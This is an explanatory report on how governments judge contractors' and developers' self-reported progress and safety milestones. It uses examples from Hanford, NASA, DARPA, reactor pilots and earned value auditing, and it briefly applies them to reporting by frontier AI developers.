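# Government oversight of self-reported progress and safety milestones

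## Why governments depend on developers' own progress reports

Governments pay for, license or simply watch many large technical projects that others carry out, such as spacecraft, railways, nuclear cleanups and, more recently, the most capable AI models. Most of what they know about these projects comes from self-reports, which are statements about progress or safety by the organisation doing the work. Agencies judge self-reports using several tools, including agreed milestones, cost and schedule accounting, inspections, safety statistics, outside checks and penalties. They need these tools because the organisation nearly always knows more about the project than the agency does.

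### A monthly report from Hanford

The Department of Energy pays companies to clean up Hanford, a site in Washington State where the United States made plutonium for nuclear weapons. One of them, CH2M HILL Plateau Remediation Company, had a ten-year contract worth about $5.9 billion and had to report to the department every month. The executive summary of its *CHPRC Monthly Performance Report June 2012* (2012) contains no bad news. The company reported that it had removed 170 of the 232 gloveboxes (sealed cabinets with built-in gloves for handling dangerous material) from the Plutonium Finishing Plant. At another facility, it had finished moving radioactive capsules six months early. It counted 12 first-aid cases in June and no injury serious enough to be "recordable".

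In an appendix containing its *Contract Performance Reports* (2012), the company wrote that it was "unlikely that the current baseline schedule dates can be met" for the same Plutonium Finishing Plant, and that it would certainly not recover the extra cost. The baseline is the approved plan of work, cost and dates against which an agency measures progress. The company still expected to meet the later, legally binding dates for the plant.

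The appendix also gives the company's reasons for June's good schedule figures. Measured by earned value (the budgeted cost of completed work), the company did $4.9 million more work than planned that month. Three projects had gains totaling about $4.5 million, and the company gave a change to the plan as the main cause of each. In one of them, it had postponed work on a waste site to later years.

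From this document alone, the Energy Department could check the arithmetic and compare one month with another. The company's May report on the plant, *Nuclear Materials Stabilization and Disposition of PFP* (2012), has a running total of 167 gloveboxes and hoods after two removals that month, so 170 a month later is believable. The department could also catch errors. The company listed a plan due on 30 June as completed on 30 September, though it prepared the document on 19 July. It labelled a $3.9 million schedule gain "unfavorable". For one of the June gains, it cited one plan change in the overview and a different one in the appendix. These are probably clerical errors. A careful official would ask the company about them, but the answer would be another self-report.

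The official could not tell from the report alone whether the 170 gloveboxes had been removed, whether the 62 still in place were the most contaminated, or whether someone had been hurt in June and kept quiet about it. This information gap exists because the government sees a report of work that the developer sees directly. ("Developer" here means whoever does the work, including demolition.) The company used about 1,500 person-months of labour that June and spent $28.9 million, but the standard forms have no line for most of what those workers saw.

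Some of the gap between what developers know and what officials see is deliberate, because reports cost money to write and take time to read. NASA's procurement rules require monthly financial reports on cost-type contracts that are worth at least $500,000 and run for a year or more. NASA (2018) estimated that contractors file these reports on about 500 contracts. It put the effort at nine hours per report, reasoning that the figures should come straight from the contractor's existing accounts. NASA's contract clause also makes the contractor responsible for the accuracy of its subcontractors' costs, so officials may see a subcontractor's figures only as the contractor reports them.

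Most self-reports are built around milestones, which are defined events or states taken to show that a stage of work is complete. A progress milestone, such as removing the last glovebox, is about what the developer has built (or, at Hanford, taken apart) or what a system can do. A safety milestone is about a hazard being absent, measured or kept within a limit. The company reported in *Spent Nuclear Fuel Stabilization and Disposition* (2012) that before it began processing radioactive sludge in June 2012, it finished an assessment of its own readiness and then worked through a list of remaining items. Anyone with access to the building can count gloveboxes, but confirming that a plant is ready to start requires judging what might go wrong in it, which is harder, especially from a report.

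### Why a report can be wrong

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a paper on what AI companies should tell governments, warns that developers may misreport "inadvertently or deliberately". Misreporting can range from honest optimism to selective presentation to deception, and it helps to distinguish the three.

When optimism is honest, the person reporting believes the figure. Planners know that ground conditions, changes of scope and complexity delay projects. But according to the research in Conversable Economist's *Infrastructure projects history of understated costs and overstated benefits* (2021), they keep underestimating these problems in their current project and overestimating their own countermeasures. The Hanford contractor, for example, found that the walls of some basins were much thicker than it had estimated, and that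 many waste sites had more and worse contamination than it had expected.

Selective presentation can mislead even when every figure is true. A large project usually has several cost estimates and several calculations of actual cost, and managers may pick the pair that gives the smallest overrun, as Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*. An overrun measured from the budget at the signing of the contract is on average smaller than one measured from the budget at the decision to build. Both measures are legitimate, the first for judging the contractor and the second for testing whether the people who approved the project had good information. Hanford's June summary is a mild example of selective presentation, since the company did disclose the delay, though not on the pages a busy reader would look at.

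Deception means knowingly reporting a false figure or hiding one that matters. Researchers disagree about how common it is. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2006) concluded that the low estimates behind public works are "best explained by strategic misrepresentation, that is, lying". It argued that honest mistakes should shrink as planners learn, yet cost estimates had not improved in eighty years. A reply in Access Magazine (2016) accepted this pattern but disputed that promoters were lying. It argued that they first persuade themselves that the project must happen, and then subconsciously arrive at numbers that justify it.

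The statistics cannot show whether forecasters are lying or believe their own forecasts, because either would produce a lasting bias in one direction. In 2018 Flyvbjerg and colleagues called the root cause "behavioral bias" and discussed deliberate and non-deliberate underestimation together. Their evidence also comes mostly from forecasts that promoters made to get a project approved, when the temptation to underestimate is presumably strongest, so it is an imperfect guide to monthly reports on work already under way. They did describe a later version of the problem, in which managers hide overruns for as long as they can and the estimate then jumps well into delivery.

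The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Threatening an honest optimist with a fine does little, since he already believes his forecast. Comparing the forecast with the outcomes of similar finished projects helps more. Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend this method, called reference class forecasting. To counter selective presentation, the agency can set the report's format in advance. NASA's blank form, the *Monthly Contractor Financial Management Report* (2011), puts actual cost beside planned cost, and the contractor's own estimate of the remaining cost beside the balance of the contract, so a contractor cannot quietly leave out the less flattering column.

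Deception calls for independent verification, in which someone who does not depend on the claimant checks the claim using evidence the claimant did not select. In *Misrepresentation Drives Projects*, Flyvbjerg wanted independent specialists to examine promoters' forecasts, though he thought it naive to expect misrepresentation to stop easily. An agency that has only the report usually cannot tell which of the three causes it is dealing with, so it has reason to verify even when nobody suspects the company of anything.

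### Buyer, regulator or onlooker

What an agency can do about a doubtful report depends on where it stands in relation to the company.

A buyer can withhold payment, and it can use the contract to require reports in an exact format that cover cost as well as safety. For its Savannah River site in fiscal year 2012, the U.S. Department of Energy (2018) made $48.95 million in fees available to the contractor and paid out 85 percent. In addition to the contractor's account, the department had monthly reports to a fee board from its own senior managers on the site, based on what they had observed. Two parts of the department judged their own programmes separately, and one paid 97 percent of its available fee while the other paid 69 percent. The department, not the contractor, wrote the ratings, which it described as subjective.

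A buyer can also decline to pay for partial progress. At one Hanford plant, according to the trade newsletter Weapons Complex Monitor, the department awarded no further provisional fee and left the final evaluation until the contractor had demolished the building, a result that is hard to misreport. But the buyer usually wants the project too, and officials who argued for it may not want to hear that it is late.

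A regulator can withhold permission. PG&E's *June 2020 Monthly Progress Report* (2020) covers groundwater cleanup at a gas compressor station in California. The company sent such a report to a state agency and the federal Interior Department by the tenth of every month, although neither was its customer. It reported separately on compliance with environmental requirements. A regulator can normally ask only about matters relevant to the permission at stake, so it has a weaker claim than a buyer to see the company's costs. Its access can still be extensive. Kolt and colleagues note that aviation regulators may carry out sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology, and that financial regulators get privileged access to new financial products.

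Refusing permission is a crude sanction, however, because a regulator that halts a groundwater cleanup leaves the contamination where it is, and the company knows this. Deadlines can also be disputed. At Hanford, the Energy Department is its contractors' customer, but it must itself answer to Washington State and the federal Environmental Protection Agency under a cleanup pact, the Tri-Party Agreement. In June 2022, the department's *Office of River Protection TPA Monthly Report* (2022) still listed several commitments due in April 2015 as "In Dispute". Kolt and colleagues also warn that a legal duty to disclose safety tests could deter some developers from testing rigorously.

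An onlooker can only ask for information or publish what it has. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a federal body that reviews safety at American nuclear weapons sites, is close to this position. It can require the Energy Department to send it reports, but it cannot fine a contractor or close a plant. In mid-2012 the board published its list of unresolved safety issues at projects in design and construction, with four new entries, and singled out Hanford's waste treatment plant and the plutonium facility at Los Alamos (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2012). Such publication can embarrass a department into acting, and the board has no project of its own to protect. But the board still depends on what others report. After it set the department a reporting requirement in October 2011, the department's answer, the *DOE Response to Board October 6, 2011, Reporting Requirement*,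 enclosed a self-report from the contractor whose facility was in question, in the form of a corrective action plan by CH2M HILL.

### Checking results or checking methods

An agency in any of these positions also has to decide whether to ask about methods or results. Under prescriptive oversight, the government specifies the materials, procedures and tests, and checks that the developer follows them. Under performance-based oversight, it specifies and checks results and leaves the methods to the developer. For example, a prescriptive contract for a monitoring well might specify the drilling technique and crew size, while a performance-based one would specify the depth, the water quality data the well must supply and the deadline.

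The case for the performance-based approach is strong because the developer usually knows more about how to do the work and discovers things on site that nobody could have written into a rule beforehand, like the thickness of those basin walls. It also finds better methods as it works. The Hanford contractor reported that faster drilling and fewer support staff had put its drilling costs $2.4 million under budget. It also saved money by sending some waste to a different treatment plant than planned, after getting a waiver from the department. Under a fully prescriptive regime, every such improvement would need a waiver.

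Detailed rules also go out of date, especially quickly in fast-moving fields. Kolt and colleagues point out that early drafts of the European Union's AI Act did not address foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that many AI products now use. And a developer that followed the government's instructions exactly has an excuse when the result fails.

Performance-based oversight makes agencies rely more heavily on self-reports. An inspector can check today whether a weld follows the specified procedure, but not whether a project will go twenty years without a serious accident. If that is the required result, the agency has to accept some earlier indicator, which the developer will often be the one to measure. (The Hanford savings are the contractor's own figures.) An agency that stops following methods may also lose the expertise it needs to question results. Performance-based oversight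 therefore works well where someone other than the developer can observe the result in time to act on it, and is much riskier where no one else can, as with many safety milestones.

### Where AI developers stand

Governments mostly regulate or observe frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. When governments buy AI services, they usually buy a finished product. They do not commission the model or pay for it in stages, so they cannot withhold payment when a developer misses a safety milestone.

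Much of the early reporting rested on promises. Kolt and colleagues recount that several leading developers had promised the US government that they would report their systems' capabilities and limitations, and that some had offered British authorities early access to models for safety research. Under these arrangements governments were well-connected observers, and reporting laws have since moved some of them part of the way towards being regulators. The same paper contains a proposal for developers to pay money in at the start and get it back in instalments for as long as they reported in good faith. Whoever held the money could then withhold payment, as a buyer can, if a developer stopped doing so.

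## Milestones and the tests for meeting them

An agency that pays a company in instalments uses milestones to decide when the company has earned each one. A milestone has five parts: an event, acceptance criteria, evidence, a judge and a consequence. One such event was the removal of the last glovebox from Hanford's plutonium plant. The acceptance criteria are the conditions, set in advance, that the contractor must satisfy to meet the milestone. They might specify whether a glovebox counts as removed once workers have disconnected it or only once it has left the building. The evidence could be the contractor's tally, photographs or an inspector's walk through the plant. Somebody then judges whether the evidence meets the criteria, and the consequence could be a payment, permission to start the next stage or favourable publicity.

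Companies and agencies usually announce only the event, but readers also need the other four parts to judge what a completed milestone is worth.

### How milestone payment works

In 2005, NASA set aside $500 million to help private companies develop transport to low Earth orbit through a programme called Commercial Orbital Transportation Services (COTS), which ran from 2006 to 2013. NASA set a fixed price for each milestone and paid it when the company achieved the result, whatever the work had cost. A company that stopped making progress therefore received no further payments. A 2009 review by GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, found that the vast majority of the programme's spending had gone on milestone payments. According to the online encyclopedia Surf Wiki, NASA ended its agreement with one of the first two companies, Rocketplane Kistler, for insufficient progress and replaced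 the company with Orbital Sciences in 2008.

NASA later used a similar structure for carrying astronauts. NASA's *Boeing Commercial Crew Transportation Capability Contract (CCtCap)* is a firm-fixed-price contract, so the price stays the same if the work costs Boeing more than expected. The initial award was $1.976 billion. A separate appendix covers the acceptance criteria and payments. Other clauses cover anomaly investigations and NASA's insight, meaning its ability to see Boeing's work and data without directing the work.

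The US Energy Department modelled its Milestone-Based Fusion Development Program partly on COTS. The program funds companies that hope to generate power by fusing light atoms, which nobody has yet done commercially. The department picks a company, and the two sides negotiate the milestones and a payment for each. The company does the work and submits a completion report, which a panel of experts approves or rejects using criteria set beforehand, as Commonwealth Fusion Systems explained in *If scaled up, DOE Milestone program could truly catalyze fusion energy*. The department pays only after approval, and the company bears more than half the cost, according to the Department of Energy's *New Awards from DOE Will Support Acceleration of Commercial Fusion Energy*.

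The Department of Energy chose eight companies in 2023 but did not finish negotiating the milestones with them until June 2024. Nuclear News' *DOE opens Milestone fusion pilot plant program to new companies and teams* (2025) called these "protracted negotiations over program metrics". The delay was probably worthwhile, since it is easier to agree on a criterion before either side knows whom it will favour.

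The evidence is the weaker part of the arrangement. Commonwealth Fusion Systems reported in *SPARC progress, DOE Milestone approvals reflect CFS power plant maturity* that fourteen independent experts reviewed the power plant design it submitted. But a panel that works from a completion report sees the evidence the company chose to include, and experts are better at spotting a bad argument than a missing test result. Some milestones avoid this problem, such as the company's milestone of getting approval for a radioactive materials licence, which it could not grant itself. Failure is harder to define for another of its milestones, workforce development.

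Milestone payments also depend on Congress appropriating the money. Congress authorised nearly $500 million for the fusion programme over five years but had appropriated only $90 million when the department announced the agreements, according to E&E News' *White House forges deals with fusion pioneers*.

### Testing a company's roadmap

In its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, uses milestones mainly to find out whether anyone can build an industrially useful quantum computer by 2033. DARPA defines this as a machine whose computational value exceeds its cost. Quantum computers use quantum effects to attempt calculations that ordinary computers cannot manage, and many companies have published roadmaps for building a useful one. A government team examines each company's plan in three stages.

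| Stage | What the team examines | Expected length | Maximum award | Active companies, 8 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The concept for the machine | 6 months | $1 million | Google Quantum AI, Quandela |
| B | The research plan, its risks and the prototypes needed | About 12 months | $15 million | Nord Quantique, Photonic, Quantinuum, Quantum Motion, QuEra, Silicon Quantum Computing, Xanadu |
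| C | Whether the company can build the machine as designed and operate it as intended, including hardware tests | About 36 months | $300 million | Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM, IonQ, Microsoft, PsiQuantum |

DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Topic (QBIT)* (2026) sets the Stage A payments at up to $150,000 for a kickoff meeting, $500,000 for a design review and $350,000 for a final report. The deliverable in each case is a "milestone report", so a company could apparently collect the full $1 million even if its concept persuades nobody. The government decides separately, at its discretion, whether the company goes on to Stage B. This separation is sensible because it lets DARPA pay companies for opening their designs to scrutiny and still turn them down.

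DARPA also protects the judges' independence. It may bar an organisation that wins work as an evaluator from competing as a developer, and it told applicants that it would judge proposals against its criteria and not against each other. The central criterion, computational value, is a weakness because DARPA expects to measure it in dollars but also expects each company to describe how to quantify the value of its own machine.

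DARPA (2025) announced nearly 20 companies for Stage A in April of that year, and ExecutiveGov later listed 11 that had advanced to Stage B. On 7 October 2026 DARPA moved four of the 11 into Stage C, as The Vanguard USA reported in *DARPA adds four teams to final stage of quantum benchmarking*. They joined Microsoft and PsiQuantum, which had come through an earlier pilot programme. DARPA lists only companies with active contracts, so a company missing from the list may have failed, dropped out or be waiting for its next contract.

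Even a clear rejection need not be final. DARPA dropped Atom Computing from the pilot although the company had a working machine and, in October 2023, announced an array with 1,180 qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer). The website PostQuantum inferred that the evaluators cared less about existing qubits than about a credible path to a useful machine. Atom Computing is now in Stage C, but outsiders cannot tell whether its plan improved or the first judgement was too harsh.

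Companies have claimed more in their publicity than testing has so far established. When IBM reached Stage C, its research director said that this "validates the strength of IBM's path" to a fault-tolerant machine, one that corrects its own errors. But by IBM's description, the first two stages consisted of analysing plans, and the government team will now test the hardware. IonQ called its promotion "a significant vote of confidence" and announced an agreement worth up to $300 million, most of which may depend on future funding decisions. The evaluators have found these plans good enough to test, but they have not yet established that the machines will work.

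### Passing a narrow test

On 4 November 2019, Boeing tested the escape system of Starliner, the capsule it was developing under its NASA contract. Its engines had to carry the capsule away from a stand in New Mexico, as they would if a rocket were about to explode on the launch pad. The escape worked, but one of the three main parachutes did not open. Boeing (2019) described this as "a deployment anomaly, not a parachute failure". NASA said that the test had met its primary objectives and that two parachutes were "acceptable for the test parameters and crew safety".

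The journalist Keith Cowing partly disagreed, under the headline *Boeing Starliner Pad Abort Test Was Technically A Success* (2019), which continued with a "But". If the acceptance criteria already allowed a landing on two parachutes, NASA was right to accept the test. Engineers include a spare parachute because one might fail. SpaceNews reported that NASA and Boeing said Starliner was designed to land safely with one main parachute out, so the allowance probably existed before the test. A copy of the criteria dated before the test would be stronger evidence than a statement made after it.

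Three days later, Boeing (2019) presented the missing parachute almost as a bonus, because the test had shown that two parachutes could carry the full weight. By then Boeing also knew that the third had failed to deploy because someone had not properly connected its rigging to the small pilot parachute that should have pulled it out.

That changes what the test showed. The capsule's design had passed, but its assembly had not, and the next capsule would also need assembling. Suppose that workers had a one in ten chance of misconnecting each parachute. Then about 3 percent of capsules would lose two or more, even if the mistakes were independent, and the figure would be higher if one misunderstanding affected all three. None of the seven objectives that NASA listed was about correct assembly. NASA did report that Boeing was checking whether it had followed its processes on the next vehicle,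 so nobody ignored the problem. But the most useful safety information from the test had no bearing on whether Boeing passed. (A later section covers Starliner's crewed flight.)

Criticality seems a much clearer test. A reactor is critical when its nuclear chain reaction sustains itself, a physical state that instruments can detect. President Trump's May 2025 order gave the Energy Department until 4 July 2026 "to construct, operate, and achieve criticality of at least three test reactors", according to World Nuclear News' *Valar Atomics achieves criticality in DOE Reactor Pilot Program*.

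Four reactors met the milestone. Antares Nuclear's Mark-0 went critical on 4 June, Valar Atomics' Ward 250 on 18 June, Deployable Energy's Unity on 30 June and Aalo Atomics' Aalo-X in the early hours of 4 July. The department described all but Valar's as "zero-power" demonstrations, in which the chain reaction sustains itself but the reactor produces almost no heat. Such a test checks the reactor physics but cannot show that the cooling system works at full power.

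People nevertheless read much more into the word "criticality". KSL's *Valar Atomics' nuclear reactor reaches criticality in Utah* described the president's goal as bringing three reactors "online", which many readers would take to mean supplying electricity. UA Get Involved's *Reactor Pilot Program Hits Important Milestone* (2026), published on a union website, said that criticality "officially signifies the viability" of the reactors. The Department of Energy (2026) itself claimed that the Antares test "confirms that the reactor can operate safely". A zero-power test cannot support a claim that broad, and in the same announcement the department expected electricity only from later reactors, in 2027 and beyond.

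The count was also open to argument. Nuclear News' *Aalo Atomics achieves criticality on July 4* (2026) noted that Deployable took part in a separate initiative, the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad. If only the pilot programme's own companies count, the third reactor was Aalo's, which went critical on the day of the deadline. World Nuclear News also described the pilot as a way to test reactors outside the national laboratories, yet three of the four reactors went critical at Idaho National Laboratory.

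Under the wording of the order, the department met its target with one reactor to spare, which was a real achievement. Department of Energy (2026) quoted Aalo's president as saying that the company went from breaking ground to a chain reaction in eight months. Kincer and Houghtalen (2026), writing for the energy policy group ClearPath, concluded that the goal had been conservative. It might be fairer to call it narrow. A company with a fixed deadline for criticality has an incentive to choose the least demanding test that counts, and the department that announced the success had also authorised the reactors and wanted the target met.

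### Eight milestones out of ten

Counting milestones creates another problem, because one may be far harder than the rest. SpaceX is developing a version of Starship to land NASA's astronauts on the Moon. In an update reprinted by Texas Border Business, the company said it had completed 49 milestones for the lander, the vast majority on time or early, and had received money only for completed ones. One was a demonstration of life support in a full-scale cabin with several people inside.

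GAO, which used a different list of events, found that as of September 2023 the programme had delayed eight of 13 key events by at least six months. It also found that SpaceX still had a large amount of complex work to do, including learning to store and transfer propellant in orbit. Both accounts can be accurate, since they cover different events at different dates. But the propellant work is essential, because Starship uses nearly all its propellant to reach orbit, as the news report *SpaceX teases simplified Starship as alarms sound over Moon landing delays* explained. It has to refuel there before it can take the cabin and its life support to the Moon.

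SpaceX had planned the first propellant transfer between two ships for 2025. The Space Review reported a delay to 2026, and during 2026 the newsletter Moon Monday still reported no sign of the transfer. According to NASA, SpaceX had set out on an earlier flight to move propellant between tanks inside a single ship, which is much easier. Exterra JSC's *Starship Development Accelerates Toward Lunar Missions* later listed "in-space propellant transfer" among the capabilities that recent tests had demonstrated, without distinguishing transfers within one ship from transfers between two.

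A count of completed milestones can be very misleading. Suppose a company has a $100 million contract with ten milestones, and the agency pays $10 million for each. The first eight cost the company $4 million each, and it has a 98 percent chance of passing each one. The last two cost $34 million each, and it has a 60 percent chance of passing each one.

| | First eight milestones | Last two milestones |
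|---|---|---|
| Share of the count | 80% | 20% |
| Cost to the company | $32 million | $68 million |
| Payment from the agency | $80 million | $20 million |
| Chance of passing them all | 85% | 36% |

After the eighth milestone, the company can truthfully announce that it has completed 80 percent of its milestones, though it has done only 32 percent of the work by cost. The chance of finishing the whole project has risen only from 31 percent at the start to 36 percent, so the eight successes give the agency almost no evidence about whether the project will work.

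The payments make matters worse, because the company has received $48 million more than it has spent and must spend another $68 million to earn the last $20 million. It might continue anyway to protect its reputation or win the orders that would follow. It might also ask for more money, and the agency would find it hard to refuse after paying 80 percent of the price.

The obvious remedy is to match payments to cost and risk, so that most of the money is paid for the last two milestones. Another is to withhold some of the money. *Payment Plan GPS III* (2016), which set terms for launching a GPS satellite, limited the launch company to 80 percent of the price until it had delivered the satellite to orbit. Such a cap has to reflect where the costs fall. In the invented example, an 80 percent cap would change nothing, because the company has received exactly 80 percent.

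Doing easy work first is often right. A company cannot test refuelling in orbit before it has a ship that reaches orbit, and a small firm may need early payments to survive. But the number of milestones met is a poor measure of how close the project is to completion. If a company can test a hard question early and cheaply, for example with a prototype, the agency should make that test an early milestone and pay well for it.

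### Changing the test afterwards

An agency can also turn a missed milestone into a met one by changing the criteria or the plan. This is sometimes legitimate, because engineers learn things during a project and a criterion written five years earlier may no longer test anything useful.

The lunar lander project shows how setting a baseline, though not improper, can obscure earlier delays. GAO's count of eight delayed events came three months before NASA established the project's cost and schedule baselines in December 2023. The Space Bucket's *Is The Lunar Starship Program On Schedule?* quoted a later GAO finding that the project was within those baselines. A project can be well behind its original dates and still be on time against a baseline drawn up after the delays, so a reader who sees only "within baseline" would not know about them. The Hanford contractor's gains from postponed work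 raised the same problem on a smaller scale.

When an agency announces a narrow criterion beforehand, everyone knows what a pass will leave untested. Before astronauts land on the Moon, NASA requires SpaceX to land a Starship there without a crew and take off again, but it is "not asking for a full return", an official told Spaceflight Now in *Starship booster catch brings NASA, SpaceX closer to Artemis 3 Moon landing*. Astronauts will need the lander to do more than that, and NASA can look for other evidence about the rest of the journey.

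Vague criteria are harder to catch than revised ones because nobody has to rewrite them. If a milestone requires a reactor to be "online" or a workforce to be "developed", the company and the agency can settle on a convenient meaning once they know the result. A simple safeguard against both problems is to keep the original wording and date beside any revision, along with the name of the person who approved it, and to report whether the company would have passed the original test.

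### Who pays when the work costs more

Supporters of milestone payment can answer much of this by pointing out that if the agency pays a fixed price for results, the company bears any cost overruns, so taxpayers need not care much whether its progress reports are too optimistic. The Commercial Space Federation (2026), an industry association, argues that paying for services and results has let the US space programme do more with fewer resources.

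The evidence supports part of this. The Department of Energy credits the commercial cargo programme with helping companies build today's commercial launch industry with fairly modest federal spending. SpaceX reportedly funds over 90 percent of Starship's costs itself. If so, it has far more of its own money in the project than NASA's, unlike the company in the invented example. DARPA gets similar protection by limiting its Stage C payments to half of what a company spends each year on developing its machine. In fusion, Nuclear News reported that an Energy Department programme manager said in a June 2025 webinar that the eight companies had raised over $350 million since the department's initial $46 million. Investors might have provided much of that anyway. The department plans to fund later phases only for teams that met their first milestones.

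The protection weakens if officials keep intervening in the work. The Commercial Space Federation complains that some buyers sign fixed-price contracts and then manage them like cost-plus ones, in which the government reimburses the company's costs and adds a fee. The protection also depends on companies being willing to take the risk. According to Surf Wiki, some have lost heavily on fixed-price contracts and others have refused to bid, which could leave an agency with one supplier and little power to threaten it.

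A fixed price limits what the government pays but does nothing directly about delays or safety. In May 2011, GAO's Cristina Chaplain testified to Congress on how NASA was managing delays in the commercial cargo programme (*Commercial Launch Vehicles*, 2011). If the lunar lander is years late, SpaceX may absorb the extra cost, but NASA's astronauts still have to wait. A company losing money on a contract also has a reason to skip tests that the acceptance criteria do not require. How these effects balance out in fusion is still unknown. The National Academies' *Accelerating the Path to U.S. Fusion Power* is a planned study of the benefits and drawbacks of the department's milestone approach, but its committee was still being formed.

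## Earned value and other reports of cost and schedule

A count of milestones gives an easy milestone the same weight as a hard one. Earned value, a method the Pentagon developed in the 1960s, weights each piece of work by its budget instead. It can also show that a project is in trouble even when its spending matches the plan.

### How the calculation works

Before work starts, the contractor divides the project into pieces, gives each piece a budget and puts them all on a calendar. The result is the baseline. A large project can have more than 100,000 pieces, as Christensen (1999) noted in *Value Cost Management Report to Evaluate the Contractor's Estimate at Completion*. The contractor then reports three running totals every month:

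- Planned value (PV) is the budget for the work that it should have finished by now.
- Earned value (EV) is the budget for the work that it has finished.
- Actual cost (AC) is what it spent on the work it has done.

Suppose a project has a budget of $100 million, and by the end of June the contractor should have finished work budgeted at $50 million. The contractor has spent $50 million, but the work it has finished was budgeted at only $40 million. An official who compares only spending with the plan sees nothing wrong. The last column of the table shows what happens if the contractor claims to have finished work budgeted at $48 million.

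| Measure | Formula | EV of $40 million (true) | EV of $48 million (inflated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost variance | EV − AC | −$10 million | −$2 million |
| Schedule variance | EV − PV | −$10 million | −$2 million |
| Cost performance index (CPI) | EV ÷ AC | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Schedule performance index (SPI) | EV ÷ PV | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Estimate at completion | AC + (total budget − EV) ÷ CPI | $125 million | about $104 million |

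A negative variance or an index below 1 means the project is over budget or behind schedule. In the true column, the contractor completes 80 cents' worth of work for every dollar it spends, and has finished 80 percent of the work scheduled to date. The estimate at completion adds the likely cost of the remaining work to the money already spent. The remaining work was budgeted at $60 million but would cost $75 million at the contractor's present efficiency. Added to the $50 million already spent, that would bring the cost of the whole project to $125 million.

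This forecast assumes that the contractor will remain as inefficient as it has been so far. An optimist could assume that the remaining work will go to plan, for a total of $110 million. A pessimist could argue that catching up will cost extra and divide the remaining work by the product of the two indices, for a total of about $144 million.

The evidence, at least in defence, favours pessimistic forecasts of final cost over optimistic ones. Christensen cited research on completed defence contracts which found that once a project was 20 percent complete, its cumulative cost index never changed by more than 10 percent, and any change was usually for the worse. He therefore treated the forecast based on the cost index as a reasonable minimum for the final cost. But a RAND study he cited found that contractors' own estimates had been too low for more than twenty years.

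The inflated column shows how much the forecast depends on the contractor's honesty. Claiming an extra $8 million of work cuts the forecast overrun from $25 million to about $4 million. The effect is so large because the false claim both reduces the remaining work in the formula and makes the contractor look more efficient.

The contractor cannot overstate its progress forever. Suppose that in July it spends another $10 million, finishes $8 million worth of work and reports honestly. The total value of its finished work is now $48 million, which it already claimed in June, so the July report shows $10 million spent and no work done. If it had corrected the claim before doing any more work, the report would have shown negative work. Auditors have found both patterns in real data, though clerical errors can also produce them.

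### How a contractor can look better than it is

A contractor can report a flattering figure without lying, because someone has to decide how much credit an unfinished task deserves, and the person in charge of a design may sincerely believe it is 80 percent complete. Giving no credit until a task is finished works well for tasks that last a few weeks. For a design that takes two years, that rule would make the reports useless for most of that time, so agencies often have to accept an estimate or agree on intermediate steps that each earn a fixed amount of credit.

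Management and site security have no product to measure, so the contractor normally earns the full value planned for them each month simply because time passes. Suppose $20 million of the $50 million planned in the example was for such work. Then the contractor earned that $20 million automatically and only $20 million of the $30 million planned for building things. The schedule index for the building work was therefore 0.67, not the reported 0.8.

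The contractor can also give early tasks too much of the budget. Suppose another project has a budget of $100 million, but each half of the work will cost $60 million. If the contractor divides the budget equally, it will have spent $60 million at the halfway point to earn $50 million, and the formula will give a correct forecast of $120 million for the final cost. If it instead budgets $60 million for the first half and $40 million for the second, it will appear to be on budget at that point, and the forecast will be $100 million.

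The best time to catch this is at the start. The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 34*, a set of rules in force since 1 February 2026, requires officials and the contractor to review the baseline together within 180 days of the contract award. They check that it covers all the work in a logical sequence, that the resources are adequate and that they have identified the risks. But the contractor will usually know better than the officials what each task should cost.

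Changing the baseline later, or rebaselining, can erase past overruns and delays from a contractor's reports. If the contractor in the first example gets a new budget of $125 million and permission to erase its past variances, its next report can show planned value, earned value and actual cost all at $50 million. Both indices return to 1, although nobody has done any more work. Like a change to acceptance criteria, rebaselining can be legitimate. AI developers also revise their safety frameworks, sometimes for good reasons. The Department of Defense requires a contractor that wants to plan for an overrun to ask permission, forecast the growth in cost or schedule and state whether it will keep the old variances.

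Finally, earned value does not measure quality unless a task must pass a quality test to count as finished. The workers who misconnected Starliner's parachute could have earned the full value of that task. Repairing such a mistake later adds cost but no earned value, so the index falls only after someone discovers the mistake.

The Congressional Research Service's *Earned Value Management (EVM) as an Oversight Tool for Major Capital Investments* (2007) sensibly argues that earned value figures can prompt questions, but that an agency usually needs other evidence to learn why a project is late or whether it is worth continuing.

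### What auditors found

GAO has repeatedly compared contractors' data with its own standards. In 2015 it examined 17 months of reports from two James Webb Space Telescope contractors, Northrop Grumman and Harris. GAO's *Case Study 25* describes unexplained entries for negative work, work performed but not scheduled, and costs with no corresponding work. Many of Northrop Grumman's anomalies were small, from a few thousand dollars to tens of thousands.

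The contractors' forecasts were probably more worrying, because both companies' estimates at completion were out of line with their past performance and lower than GAO's entire range of independent estimates. On GAO's recommendation, NASA wrote to both contractors in February 2016 and required them to explain every anomaly. The telescope, then due to launch in October 2018, launched in December 2021. The small anomalies showed that nobody had been asking about odd figures, though they do not explain that delay.

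The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a similar problem with a new air traffic control system called En Route Automation Modernization. GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (2008) found that the contractor sometimes reported spending money without accomplishing work, and at other times accomplishing work while crediting money back to the government. Programme officials could not explain either anomaly. Of the three FAA programmes GAO studied that already collected earned value data, only one adequately checked that the data were reliable. The FAA's oversight office had reported that 74 percent of the agency's major programmes fully complied with the national standard for earned value systems, but the office's assessments were not thorough enough to find anomalies in the data.

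The following year, GAO's *Information Technology* (2009) examined 16 large information technology investments across eight agencies and found that managers had not put key practices in place in 13 of them. Some schedules, for instance, had activities in the wrong order, which makes planned value unreliable from the start. Most of the agencies also lacked adequate rules on when a programme could change its baseline. The programmes' total costs had already grown by about $2 billion, and GAO forecast another $1 billion of overruns, about 80 percent of it from two programmes. GAO had picked the investments with the highest development spending, so these results may not apply to smaller projects.

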